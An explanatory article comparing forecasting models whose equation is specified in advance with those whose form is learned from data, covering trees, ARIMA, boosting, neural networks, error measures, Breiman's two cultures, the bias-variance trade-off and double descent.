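# Statistical forecasting and machine learning: specified versus learned model form

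## What it means to specify a model's form or to learn it

Forecasting from data means using recorded values to estimate values not yet observed, such as next month's sales, tomorrow's ozone level, or whether a borrower will repay. With a *specified model*, the forecaster chooses an equation in advance, such as a straight line or a seasonal curve, and uses the data only to estimate the few numbers in it, called *parameters*. With a *learned form*, an algorithm also uses the data to find the shape of the relation between inputs and forecast, searching within a very flexible family of possible shapes. Most writers class specified models as statistics and learned forms as machine learning, although researchers dispute both labels.

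The equation y = a + bt, where t counts the periods, fits the series 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 exactly with a = 8 and b = 2, so it forecasts 22 and then 24. A regression tree instead divides the data into groups, called leaves, and forecasts the average of the values in the leaf a new case falls into. With two points per leaf, the leaves are 10 and 12, 14 and 16, and 18 and 20. Every future period falls into the last leaf, so the tree forecasts 19 for all of them.

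If growth continues, the line is exactly right and the tree misses by 3 and then 5. If the series stays at 20, the line misses by 2 and then 4, and the tree misses by 1 both times. We can't tell from the six numbers which will happen. The line depends on the forecaster's assumption about growth, while the tree depends on an assumption nobody had to write down, that future values will be like those in the latest leaf.

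Specified models typically go wrong through *misspecification*, where the chosen equation cannot match the process behind the data, whatever its parameters, as when a straight line is fitted to a series that levels off. Learned models typically go wrong through *overfitting*, where they fit random variation in the sample and so forecast new data less accurately. A tree with one leaf for every data point reproduces the past exactly, including its random variation.

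### Models with a specified form

Linear regression extends the straight line to several inputs:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + ε

Here ε is random noise, and the usual fitting method, least squares, picks the b's that make the sum of squared misses as small as possible. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability P, logistic regression puts the same kind of sum on the scale of log-odds:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

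Raising x₁ by one unit then multiplies the odds by e to the power b₁. With b₁ = 0.7 the odds roughly double, so an even chance becomes about two in three. The value of b₁ comes from the data, but the equation makes the effect additive on the log-odds scale whatever the data are.

For series in time, two older families do most of the work. ARIMA models forecast a series from its own past values and past errors, after differencing, which means replacing the series by its changes. In the notation of Pagliaro and Anzalone (2026), in *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning*, an ARIMA(p, d, q) model uses p past values, d rounds of differencing and q past errors. ARIMA(1, 1, 1) is therefore

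Δyₜ = c + φΔyₜ₋₁ + θεₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where Δyₜ is the change from one period to the next. In the six-point series every change is 2, so c = 2 with φ and θ at zero reproduces it, and the forecasts are again 22 and 24. An analyst traditionally chose p, d and q by hand. Nau, in *Slides on ARIMA models*, describes the routine: difference the series until the trend is gone, study how strongly it correlates with its own past, fit the model which that pattern suggests, and check whether the leftover errors still contain a pattern.

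Exponential smoothing forecasts a series from a weighted average of its past values, giving the most weight to recent ones. Its simplest version is Fₜ₊₁ = αyₜ + (1 − α)Fₜ, where y is the observed value, F is the forecast, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights on older values shrink. With α = 0.5 and the first value as the starting forecast, the six points give a forecast of about 18.1 for every future period. A fully specified model can therefore produce forecasts as flat as the tree's. Holt's version adds an equation for the trend, and the Holt–Winters version adds another for seasonality. With a starting slope of 2, Holt's method forecasts 22 and 24 for the next two periods.

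### How an algorithm finds a form

The algorithm grows a tree by repeatedly cutting the data into groups. At each step it tries every input and every possible cutting point, and keeps the cut that most reduces the sum of squared errors around the group averages. On the six points, the sum starts at 70. A cut in the middle lowers it to 16, while a cut after the second or fourth point lowers it only to 22, so the algorithm keeps the middle cut. Each half now holds three points. If a leaf must hold at least two points, neither half can be cut again, and the forecast is 18. The three pairs of the opening example fit better, with a sum of 6, but this step-by-step search never reaches them because it does not undo its first cut.

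Forecasters usually build a table in which each row holds a value to predict and the few values before it, called lags, rather than using time itself as the input. One common way to forecast several periods ahead is to feed each forecast back in as if it were an observed value. In *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, Martínez and Frías (2026) give an example in which a regression tree applied this way to a rising series forecasts 18 at all eight steps, because the tree predicts an average of past values, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

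Their best remedy is to subtract the mean of each target's lags from the target. With two lags, the targets in the six-point series become 14 − 11, 16 − 13, 18 − 15 and 20 − 17, which all equal 3. A tree with a single leaf can fit these, and adding back the latest means gives forecasts of 19 + 3 = 22 and 21 + 3 = 24. On the 23,000 yearly series of M4, a large forecasting competition, subtracting the mean from both targets and lags cut the average error of a single tree by more than half, from 7.90 to 3.39 on a scale explained below. In about 76% of those series, the future values lay outside the range of the past values.

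A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a resampled version of the data with a random subset of the inputs available at each cut. With 500 trees and the same subtraction, Martínez and Frías reached 3.17, against 3.40 for ARIMA and 3.44 for exponential smoothing. Forests do worse without such a subtraction. *4Cast Lab* (2026) compared two software packages on 59 monthly M4 series. At default settings, the tree ensembles in both packages failed on trends, for the reason the six points illustrate.

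*Gradient-boosted trees* are summed instead of averaged, and each new tree is fitted to the errors left by those before it. *SETAR-Tree* (2022) describes them as a sequential ensemble and names XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost as common software. On the six points, boosting might start from the overall mean, 15, which leaves errors of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. A tree with one cut fits −3 to the first half and 3 to the second. This moves the fitted values to 12 and 18 and leaves errors of −2, 0, 2, −2, 0 and 2 for the next tree. In practice, programs add only a fraction of each tree and take hundreds of steps. The sum can follow curves and interactions that no one specified in an equation, but it is flat beyond the last cut because every tree is constant there. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) discusses trees with a small linear equation in each leaf as one way to address this.

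Neural networks learn a form by adjusting weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the total through a curved function, and later units take the results as their inputs. The weights start at random values. Each training step makes forecasts, measures their error, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. A recurrent network also carries a memory along the series, hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b), where xₜ is the current input, hₜ₋₁ is the memory from the previous step, W, U and b are the weights, and f is the curved function.

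The benefit of learning a model's form is clearest when the pattern is unusual. In *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) generated a million values of pure noise whose spread rises and falls like a sine wave. They trained a recurrent network on these values and plotted its 80% *prediction interval*, the range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time, for the next 150 periods. The interval widened and narrowed with the wave, although nothing in the network's design specified that there was a wave or how long it was. A forecaster who knew the formula would have needed far fewer values.

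Even when a model learns its form, the researcher makes choices that limit what it can learn, starting with the inputs. In another example from Martínez and Frías, a quarterly series repeats 5, 5, 5, 10 every year. If the only input is the previous quarter, a 5 is followed by another 5 twice and by a 10 once, and the tree can do no better than forecast the average, about 6.7. Adding the value from four quarters earlier makes the forecast exact. *EasyResearch* (2026), a forecasting tool for people who do not program, expresses the input values relative to the latest one so that trees can follow trends. The researcher also chooses the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. Squared error steers forecasts towards the mean and absolute error towards the median. The other choices are the architecture (how many layers or trees, and how they connect) and the stopping rule, such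 as a minimum leaf size or a number of training rounds.

### Fitting, testing and measuring error

A model, particularly a flexible one, can fit past data closely and still forecast poorly, so forecasters hold some data out of the fitting and measure error only on that data. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency funded an attempt to predict ozone in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalled it as a formative failure. The researchers had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. They fitted large regressions to the first five years and used the last two as *test data*, on which the regressions gave too many false alarms.

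Shuffling the observations before dividing them into training and test sets lets a model train on Thursday's data to predict Wednesday's. This is *leakage*, information from the test data reaching the model before the test, and it inflates the score. Pagliaro and Anzalone recommend walking forward: training on months 1 to 12 and testing on month 13, then training on months 1 to 13 and testing on month 14, and so on. Leakage can also be subtler. Martínez and Frías compared their remedies for trend on the same yearly series they then used to compare random forests with ARIMA. The forests' lead of 0.23 is similar in size to the gaps between some of the remedies, so part of it may come from having picked the best remedy on those series.

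A test also needs a *baseline*, a simple method such as repeating the last value, which any new method has to beat. The mean absolute scaled error, or *MASE*, which Hyndman and Koehler (2006) introduced in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, builds the comparison into the score:

MASE = (mean absolute forecast error) ÷ (mean absolute error of a naive forecast over the past data)

The naive forecast is the previous value for yearly data and usually the value twelve months earlier for monthly data. A lower MASE is better, and because the score divides one error by another, the units cancel and errors in tonnes can be compared with errors in euros. In the six-point series, the naive forecast was always off by 2. If the series stays at 20, the line's mean error of 3 gives a MASE of 1.5 and the tree's mean error of 1 gives 0.5. If growth continues, the line scores 0 and the tree 2.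 A MASE above 1 does not show that a method did worse than the naive forecast over the same period, because the naive error is measured one period ahead and the method may be forecasting six periods ahead, which is why yearly scores above 3 are not unusual.

A different measure, the *AUC*, is used for yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Suppose a model gives risks of 0.8 and 0.4 to two people who later fall ill, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two who stay well. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Halving every risk would leave the AUC unchanged, so a high AUC is not evidence that the probabilities are right.

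### One series or many

The models so far have been *local*, meaning that each is fitted to a single series. A *global* model is fitted to many series together, with the same parameters for all. A shop with 10,000 products can fit 10,000 small local models or one large global model. In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) proved that the global model need not be more restrictive, even though all the series share its parameters.

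A global model can reproduce the forecasts that a local method makes for every series in a set. If all the histories differ, one function can map each history to its forecast, and that function is a global model. If two histories are identical, the local method must have given both the same forecast, since the same algorithm with the same input returns the same output, so one function can still match both. However, two series may agree over their last five values and differ before that. A global model that uses only those five values must give both series the same forecast, while local models can give them different ones, so global models often need longer histories as input.

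The proof shows that a suitable global function exists, but not that any algorithm will find it. The result matters in practice because a global model can have fewer parameters in total than separate models for each series. Fitting three parameters to each of 10,000 products means estimating 30,000 numbers, each trio from one short history, while a network shared by all the products might have only a few thousand weights. Januschowski and colleagues connect this with the mixed record of neural networks in earlier forecasting studies, which mostly fitted them to one series at a time. Pretrained forecasters, which are large networks trained once on many series and then applied to new ones without refitting, extend the pooling further.

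### Breiman's two cultures

The best-known account of the divide is Breiman's essay, which also recalled the ozone project. He pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs x into outcomes y. Data modellers assume a mechanism inside the box, such as a linear or logistic regression, estimate its parameters, and judge the model by whether it fits the data. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside as unknown, look for any function of x that predicts y, and judge it by its accuracy on new data. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers and 2% were algorithmic modellers.

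He thought this had done harm. Conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, so they may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly. One study he cited regressed university salaries on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was statistically significant, and people took that as strong evidence of discrimination, with little thought for whether a linear equation could have generated the data. The usual checks gave little protection. In his own simulation with seven inputs, standard tests did not reject a straight-line form until the curvature was extreme. He added that many different models often fit equally well.

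Leo Breiman preferred random forests for their accuracy. On a letter-recognition task, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of cases and a forest 3.4%. But he gave single trees an A+ and forests an F for *interpretability*, which is how well a person can see how a model turns inputs into a forecast. He advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

David Cox, whose survival model was among those that Breiman said medical journals used by default, replied in the same issue. He accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a purely empirical approach can be better for forecasting situations just like those in the data, as in short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting. But he said that much prediction is about different conditions, such as how an epidemic of variant CJD will develop, or what would happen to cancer rates if doctors cut their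 use of X-rays by a tenth. The further a question is from the available data, the more the answer depends on some understanding of the underlying process. Cox also preferred to start from a question rather than from a data set.

Brad Efron was more critical, writing that even on a second look the essay seemed to argue for black boxes with "lots of knobs to twiddle". He doubted the 2% and said that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. A post office can use any method that reads addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys are done to find causes. He also gave a warning that applies to many published comparisons: new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning the method that excites them.

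Later readers have mostly criticized how Breiman divided data models from algorithmic ones. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, sided with Cox and Efron and noted that the algorithmic culture combines a way of building models with a way of judging them. One can also judge a straight-line model by its test error, for example. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, pointed out that "y equals some unknown function of x, plus noise" is itself a data model, and that Breiman repeatedly conflated data models with parametric models, which a few numbers define. I think Cox's point has held up better across the literature than Breiman's division, because it depends on something a forecaster can check, namely whether the cases to predict resemble the cases on record.

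### The dispute over the labels

Januschowski and colleagues, then mostly at Amazon, called the division between statistical and machine learning forecasting "tribal". In the studies they criticise, "statistical" effectively means variants of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, while "machine learning" means everything else, or only neural networks and random forests. These labels don't reliably indicate the properties people associate with them. For example, exponential smoothing with a damped trend is a non-linear statistical method, and linear support vector regression is a linear machine learning method. Methods of both kinds produce probability forecasts.

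They propose describing a method along nine dimensions instead. Four are mathematical: whether the method is local or global, whether it produces a single number or a probability distribution, how much computation it needs, and whether it is linear and convex (convex meaning that the fitting problem has a single lowest point to find). The other five have more to do with habit and purpose. They are whether the method is data-driven or model-driven, whether it uses one model or a combination, whether it models only the future given the past or the whole series, whether it relies on theoretical guarantees, and whether it aims to explain or to predict. Some of these dimensions can be measured directly. On one set of retail data, for example, automatic exponential smoothing took about 30 milliseconds per series, while a recurrent network took an hour to train and then about 100 milliseconds per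 series.

The contrast between specified and learned form holds up fairly well against this criticism, since it is close to the critics' own dimension of model-driven versus data-driven. The criticism does weaken any claim that "machine learning" won or lost, because the cause may have been pooling, the number of parameters, or the combining of several models. Software developers have accepted this point, and *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), on a family of forecasting packages, notes that these dimensions do not match the usual categories. Other work still sorts methods by name. *From inference to prediction* (2026) classifies linear and logistic regression as *inference*, which means drawing conclusions about the process behind the data, and boosting and neural networks as prediction.

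The form of a model's equation can mislead about how the model is used, as a case from the replies to Breiman shows. Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, built a logistic regression with 162 weights by cutting 27 characteristics of borrowers into intervals. The equation had a specified form, but Hoadley used it algorithmically, ignoring the textbook tests of significance and looking only at performance on test data. The regression slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on those data, though this was one data set and Hoadley did not generalise from it.

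Automatic ARIMA selection is also a borderline case, but for a different reason. Hyndman and Khandakar's *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (2008) describes a procedure that automates the choices Nau's analyst makes by hand. It uses repeated statistical tests to set the number of differences, up to two. A stepwise search then picks p and q using a score that rewards close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. The software finds the equation, but within a family that people designed and bounded. R Documentation's *Estimate an ARIMA model* gives a default limit of six on the total number of past-value and past-error terms, including seasonal ones.

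Penalised regression blurs the line from within a single equation. The lasso, its best-known version, chooses the coefficients of a linear regression to minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

The penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, so the algorithm selects the inputs while the researcher keeps the linear form. A larger λ leaves fewer inputs, and the researcher usually chooses λ by testing on held-out data. The method's history does not fit a strict division between statistics and machine learning either. Januschowski and colleagues recount that the original article appeared in a leading statistics journal with little theory, and that the theory followed once the method had proved useful.

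### Mechanistic models

*Breiman's two cultures* (Miller, Foti and Fox, 2021) adds a third kind of model, the mechanistic model, whose equations scientists derive from a theory of the process rather than from statistical convention or an algorithm. In the standard epidemic model, people move from susceptible to exposed, then infectious, then removed. In its usual form, new infections per day equal βSI/N, where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number of infectious people, N the population and β the rate of transmission. Mechanistic models are also specified, but their parameters stand for things that exist outside the data set, and researchers can use the equations to estimate what would happen if contacts fell by half.

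The difference shows in forecasts of blood glucose for people with type 1 diabetes. Miller and colleagues found that both a standard time-series model and a recurrent network could predict a large rise in glucose after a large dose of insulin, although insulin lowers glucose. Both models had learned correlations from the records, and one likely source of the error is that people tend to take insulin around meals. A physiological simulator gets the direction right because its equations specify it. But on its own, the simulator was too rigid for real patients, whose sensitivity to insulin changes over the day and whose food diaries contain mistakes. The researchers therefore kept the simulator's equations and let a neural network, driven by a simple linear model, vary the parameters over time.

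Such hybrids have the weaknesses of their parts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups made the transmission rate in an epidemic model depend on mobility data or policy dates. Soltesz and others, cited by Miller and colleagues, used simulations to study one prominent model of this type. They concluded that it was too flexible to reliably estimate the separate effects of several public health measures, even with the epidemic equations in place.

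## Mathematical theory: what a fixed form saves and what it costs

The physiological simulator was too rigid for real patients, and the epidemic model with a varying transmission rate was too flexible for its data. In statistical theory, both failures add to the expected squared error of a forecast, and the balance between them depends on the amount of data.

### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose that outcomes follow y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true relation and ε is noise with mean zero and variance s². A forecaster fits a model to n observations and gets a forecast f̂(x). Another sample from the same process would have given a slightly different forecast, so let m(x) be the average forecast over all possible samples of that size. The miss on a new case then has three parts:

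y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − f̂(x)]

Now square both sides and average over the samples and the new noise. The products of different parts average to zero, because the new noise has nothing to do with the old sample and because f̂(x) equals m(x) on average. Only the squares remain:

expected squared error = s² + [f(x) − m(x)]² + average of [f̂(x) − m(x)]²

No model with the same inputs can remove the noise, s². The middle term is the square of the *bias*, the gap between the truth and the model's average forecast. The last term is the *variance*, which measures how much the forecast changes from sample to sample. Misspecification causes bias that more observations do not remove, and overfitting increases variance.

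For least squares the variance has a simple size. A model with one parameter can be just the average of the n observations, and such an average has variance s²/n. Each further parameter adds about the same amount again, so with p parameters

variance ≈ s²p/n

The formula s²p/n is exact on average over the inputs in the sample. For new inputs, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the limit s²γ/(1 − γ), where γ = p/n. With 50 parameters, 2,400 observations and s² = 1, the two formulas give 0.0208 and 0.0213, but they differ much more as p approaches n.

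Extra parameters also make a model fit its own sample better than it predicts new outcomes. If the form is right, the average squared error is about s²(1 − p/n) on the sample and s²(1 + p/n) on new outcomes at the same inputs. With p = 50 parameters and n = 500 observations, these are 0.9s² and 1.1s². *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) gives examples from ecology, economics, epidemiology and information systems of researchers inferring how well a model predicts from how well it fitted the sample.

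### When the wrong model forecasts better

Suppose one model has 2 parameters and a slightly wrong form, which gives it a squared bias of 0.02, and another has 50 parameters and no bias. If the noise variance s² is 1, their expected squared errors beyond the noise are 0.02 + 2/n and 50/n, where n is the number of observations. The errors are equal at n = 48/0.02 = 2,400. Below that, the smaller model forecasts better despite its wrong form. With 500 observations, the errors are 0.024 and 0.100. With 10,000, they are 0.020 and 0.005, so the larger model forecasts better.

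In general, the crossover comes at

n = s² × (extra parameters) ÷ (squared bias that they remove)

Doubling the noise variance doubles the crossover. Halving the bias cuts its square to a quarter, so the crossover rises from 2,400 to 9,600 observations. In the original case, with noise included, the larger model's error is about 7% higher at 500 observations and about 1.5% lower at 10,000. These differences are small enough that a small test set could easily rank the two models wrongly.

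Shmueli used the same split to separate two purposes. Researchers who want to explain a process try to keep bias low, because they want the equation to match their theory. Forecasters want the smallest sum of squared bias and variance, and may accept a less faithful equation to get it. Her appendix takes a true model with two inputs and asks when a forecaster should leave one out. The general condition, which she takes from Wu, Harris and McAuley, is that q × s² must exceed the variation in the outcome that comes from the q omitted inputs and that the remaining inputs cannot reproduce. For a single omitted input with coefficient b, variance v and correlation ρ with the input that stays, this becomes roughly

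s² > n × b² × v × (1 − ρ²)

Noisy data, a weak effect, highly correlated inputs, a small sample and an omitted input that hardly varies therefore all favour the smaller, false model. With s² = 1, v = 1 and b = 0.1, the forecaster should drop the input below 100 observations if the two inputs are uncorrelated, and below about 530 if their correlation is 0.9.

In the correlated case, dropping the input improves the forecast but biases the remaining coefficient, which absorbs part of the dropped input's effect. If both inputs have the same variance, the coefficient differs by 0.09 from the effect of its own input alone. Shmueli quotes a warning from Hagerty and Srinivasan that higher predictive validity does not make a model "truer". This limits Breiman's proposal to judge models by their accuracy on new data. Such a test can identify the model that forecasts better at a given sample size, but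 in a small sample that model may have the wrong form.

### The price of learning the form

The 50-parameter model in the crossover example still had a fixed form, and the right one. If the forecaster knows only that the true relation is smooth, the variance calculation changes. One way to learn a smooth relation is to estimate it separately in each small region of the inputs, using the observations that fall there. Let each region have width h along each of d inputs. A suitable local fit has a bias of about hᵏ, where k measures smoothness (k = 2 means roughly that the slope itself changes gradually). About n × hᵈ observations fall in a region, so the variance is about s²/(n × hᵈ). Wide regions raise the bias and narrow ones raise the variance. The best compromise makes h²ᵏ about equal to 1/(n × hᵈ), and the squared error then shrinks in proportion to

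n^(−2k/(2k + d))

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can improve on this rate for every function of the given smoothness, a result restated in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025). If the forecaster knows the correct parametric form, the error falls as 1/n. The table gives the extra data each case needs when k = 2.

| What the forecaster knows | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
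|---|---|---|---|
| The correct parametric form | n^(−1) | 2 times | 10 times |
| A smooth function of 1 input | n^(−4/5) | 2.4 times | 18 times |
| A smooth function of 10 inputs | n^(−2/7) | 11 times | 3,200 times |

Not knowing the form matters little with one input but a great deal with ten, because few observations lie close to any given combination of ten values. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. If a forecaster gives a model the last twelve months as separate inputs, then d = 12 and halving the error takes 16 times the data. If the number of inputs grows as fast as the logarithm of n, the guaranteed error does not fall to zero, according to *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022).

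Only further assumptions about the relation avoid this need for more data. Stone showed in 1985 that if the relation is a sum of separate smooth functions, one for each input, the error falls at the one-input rate however many inputs there are. With ten inputs, halving the error then takes 2.4 times the data, the same as with one. Boosted trees with a single cut each also produce a sum of one function per input, since each tree uses only one input. A forecaster who limits the trees in this way specifies part of the form (no interactions between inputs) and leaves the shape of each curve to the algorithm. Another option is to assume that the outcome is an unknown function of a single weighted sum of the inputs.

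A wrong parametric form also loses its 1/n rate once its variance is small, because its error cannot fall below the squared bias. A learned form has no such floor, so it eventually becomes more accurate, but this can require a very large sample. If the error of the learned form were exactly n^(−4/5), it would reach 0.02, the squared bias of the two-parameter model above, at about 130 observations. If it were n^(−2/7), it would need almost 900,000. Real problems multiply these rates by unknown constants, so the figures illustrate the effect of dimension but do not predict the sample size at which a learned form becomes more accurate. The rates also describe the hardest function in each class, and a learned model can do much better when the actual relation is simple. They assume independent observations, whereas neighbouring months in a time series carry less information than the same number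 of independent cases.

### Why one model can serve many series

A single series rarely supplies hundreds of observations, let alone hundreds of thousands. Pooling many series supplies more, and the proof by Montero-Manso and Hyndman showed that sharing one function need not restrict the forecasts. The equation

forecast for this month = last month + (same month last year − the month before that)

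is a simple example. It adds to the latest value the change that occurred at the same time last year. If a series repeats the same pattern every year, the forecast is exactly right. It is also exactly right if a series rises by 2 every month, or by 200. Nobody has estimated a separate trend or seasonal pattern for any of these series, because each history already contains the information and the equation extracts it.

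Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted one linear equation to all 617 monthly series in the M1 competition data. Its forecast error fell by almost 30% when they increased the number of past values it used from 12 to 13. They suggest that an equation using more than a year of past values can fit seasonal and non-seasonal series at the same time. With about 25 past values, and so about 25 parameters, the equation became more accurate than all their local benchmark methods, including automatic ARIMA, which used some 1,600 parameters across all the same series.

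Their theoretical explanation starts from the number of functions an algorithm can choose from. Someone who tries many functions on a sample and keeps the best one is likely to keep one that was partly lucky. If there are M candidates and N independent observations, and errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new data < error on the sample + √[(ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2N]

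With K independent series of N observations each, a local method that chooses among 3 functions for each series chooses among 3ᴷ combinations, so ln M grows in proportion to K. The number of observations, NK, also grows in proportion to K, so their ratio stays constant and adding series gives the local method almost no protection against overfitting. A global method chooses one function for all the series, so its ln M stays fixed as series are added, and the second term shrinks as 1/√K. The global model could be as complex as all the local models together and still have the same guarantee.

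A parameter stored in 64 bits can take about 2⁶⁴ values. With the M1 figures, ln M is therefore about 1,100 for the global equation, which has 25 parameters, and about 71,000 for the local models, which have 1,600. If each series is equivalent to 50 independent observations and δ is 0.05, the second term is 0.13 for the global equation and 1.07 for the local models. Errors cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for the local models.

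These are upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound on overfitting does not ensure a better forecast. Montero-Manso and Hyndman treat the comparison as a heuristic, but their experiments support it. On several sets of competition data, the local models fitted the past more closely than the global linear equation but lost more accuracy on new values. In another test, they divided the monthly M4 series at random into ten groups and fitted a separate equation to each group, and the forecasts improved. Because the groups were random, the series within each were no more alike than those in the full set, so the improvement must have come from the extra parameters, which the pooled data could support.

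The argument has practical limits. It assumes that the series are independent, but shops in one country share holidays and recessions. It concerns the average error over all series, and for any single series the local method has the better guarantee because it fits only that series. The global equation must also be flexible enough. On the monthly series of the M3 competition, the linear equation never reached the accuracy of the local methods, while a deep network came close. Januschowski and colleagues say that networks with millions of weights succeed only with enough related series.

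### More parameters than observations

Many neural networks have far more parameters than observations and fit their sample exactly, yet still predict well, although the formula s²p/n suggests that such models should predict badly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, fitted models with a growing number of randomly generated features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The test error fell and then rose, as the classical account predicts. It peaked when there were as many features as images, the point at which the fit becomes exact, and the model there could not classify digits at all. With still more features the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum, a pattern they named *double descent*.

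Beyond the peak, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the sample exactly, and the forecast depends on which set the algorithm picks. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. Hastie and colleagues note that gradient descent on a linear regression reaches this set if it starts from zero. Suppose there is one observation, y = 6, and every input equals 1. With one input, the coefficient must be 6, and its square is 36. With two inputs, the smallest solution is 3 and 3, and the sum of squares is 18. With six inputs, all the coefficients are 1, and the sum of squares is 6. More inputs allow smaller coefficients, which tend to make a smoother curve. When Belkin and colleagues fitted curves through the same ten points, the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother than the one with 40.

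Hastie and colleagues derived the whole pattern for linear regression. In the simplest case the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the model includes every input that matters. Let r² be the error, beyond the noise, from ignoring the inputs and always forecasting the mean. As the sample grows with γ = p/n held fixed, the error beyond the noise approaches

s²γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1

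r²(1 − 1/γ) + s²/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1

Below γ = 1 the error is all variance. Above it, variance falls as γ grows, while bias rises because n observations determine an ever smaller share of the p coefficients. With s² = 1 and r² = 5, the formulas give these values:

| Parameters per observation | Error beyond the noise |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 |
| 1.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 |
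| 10 | 4.6 |

The best models in this table are small, despite the second descent. Very large models can do better when the smaller ones leave out much of the true relation, so that extra inputs reduce bias. They can also do better when a few hidden factors drive both the inputs and the outcome, so that each new input is another noisy reading of the same factors. Many economic series plausibly have this structure, and according to *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023), adding many pure noise variables can then improve forecasts because they shrink the coefficients.

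The number of parameters is thus a poor measure of complexity when a method shrinks its coefficients. Ridge regression does so with a penalty z on their squares, and statisticians count its *effective* parameters as

1 + v₁/(v₁ + z) + v₂/(v₂ + z) + …

where the v's are the variances of the inputs along their main directions. With no penalty and fewer inputs than observations, every input counts fully. With an enormous penalty, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, point out that a model with 1,000 inputs has about one effective parameter, its intercept, while an unpenalised model with 15 inputs has 16. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, extended the idea to predictions at new inputs, since the older definition covers only the inputs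 in the sample.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, used a similar count to argue that the second descent does not contradict the classical curve in trees, boosting or linear regression. In their tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues had first added leaves to one tree and then, when it could grow no further, averaged more trees. Curth and colleagues varied leaves and trees separately, and neither produced a double descent. They could also move the peak by switching earlier. In linear regression, they showed that the smallest-coefficient solution equals ordinary least squares on n combinations of the inputs. Beyond the peak, extra inputs improve those combinations without adding fitted coefficients. Plotted against effective parameters, the error curves became U-shaped again.

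Their argument does not extend to deep networks, where the cause of double descent is less clear. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained image classifiers of increasing width on data in which 20% of the labels were random. Individual networks showed the usual peak, but an average over many networks, sampled to approximate Bayesian averaging, had no pronounced peak. With entirely random labels, where the best possible loss is about 2.30, single networks of one width near the peak had a loss of 8.66 and the average had a loss of 2.30. This fits the view that the peak is largely variance, because averaging removes differences between individual fits. Allerbo and Schön (2026) observe in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* that there is still no agreed way to compare complexity across types of model. This makes any plot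 of error against complexity harder to interpret.

Double descent therefore disproves the rule of thumb that a model which fits its sample exactly must forecast badly. The split of error into noise, bias and variance still holds, since it is an identity, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against concluding that larger models always generalise better. For example, the stock-market study by Guo and colleagues forecast monthly returns from windows of 12, 60 and 120 months, with up to 12,000 features built from standard economic predictors. The error peaked where the number of features equalled the number of months and then declined, as it does with images, but it never fell below the error of the historical average return. The formula above gives the same result whenever r² is no larger than s²: past the peak, the error declines towards the error from ignoring the inputs but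 never falls below it. Earlier researchers had reported a "virtue of complexity" in such forecasts. Guo and colleagues trace that gain to a model without an intercept, whose forecasts tracked the historical average.

### What the formulas cannot supply

All of these results assume that new cases come from the same process as the sample. Suppose the true relation changes after the sample ends, by a mean squared distance of 0.05. The 50-parameter model from the crossover example was unbiased for the old relation, so it now has a squared bias of 0.05. At 10,000 observations its error beyond the noise rises from 0.005 to 0.055, and ten times as much old data would lower that only to about 0.051. The two-parameter model's squared bias was 0.02 and could now be anywhere from about 0.007 to 0.13, depending on the direction of the change. Either model could now have the lower error, and the old data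 cannot show which. Januschowski and colleagues list drift in the process as a source of uncertainty separate from uncertainty about a model's parameters or structure.

Even when the process is stable, nobody can calculate the bias from the formulas, because f is unknown. The crossover example assumed a value of 0.02, and the crossover at 2,400 depended on that assumption. A forecaster can measure the total error on test data, but not how much of it is bias. Refitting each model on samples of increasing size can tell the forecaster more, because variance shrinks as the sample grows and the bias of a fixed form does not.

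## Experiments that vary the amount of data

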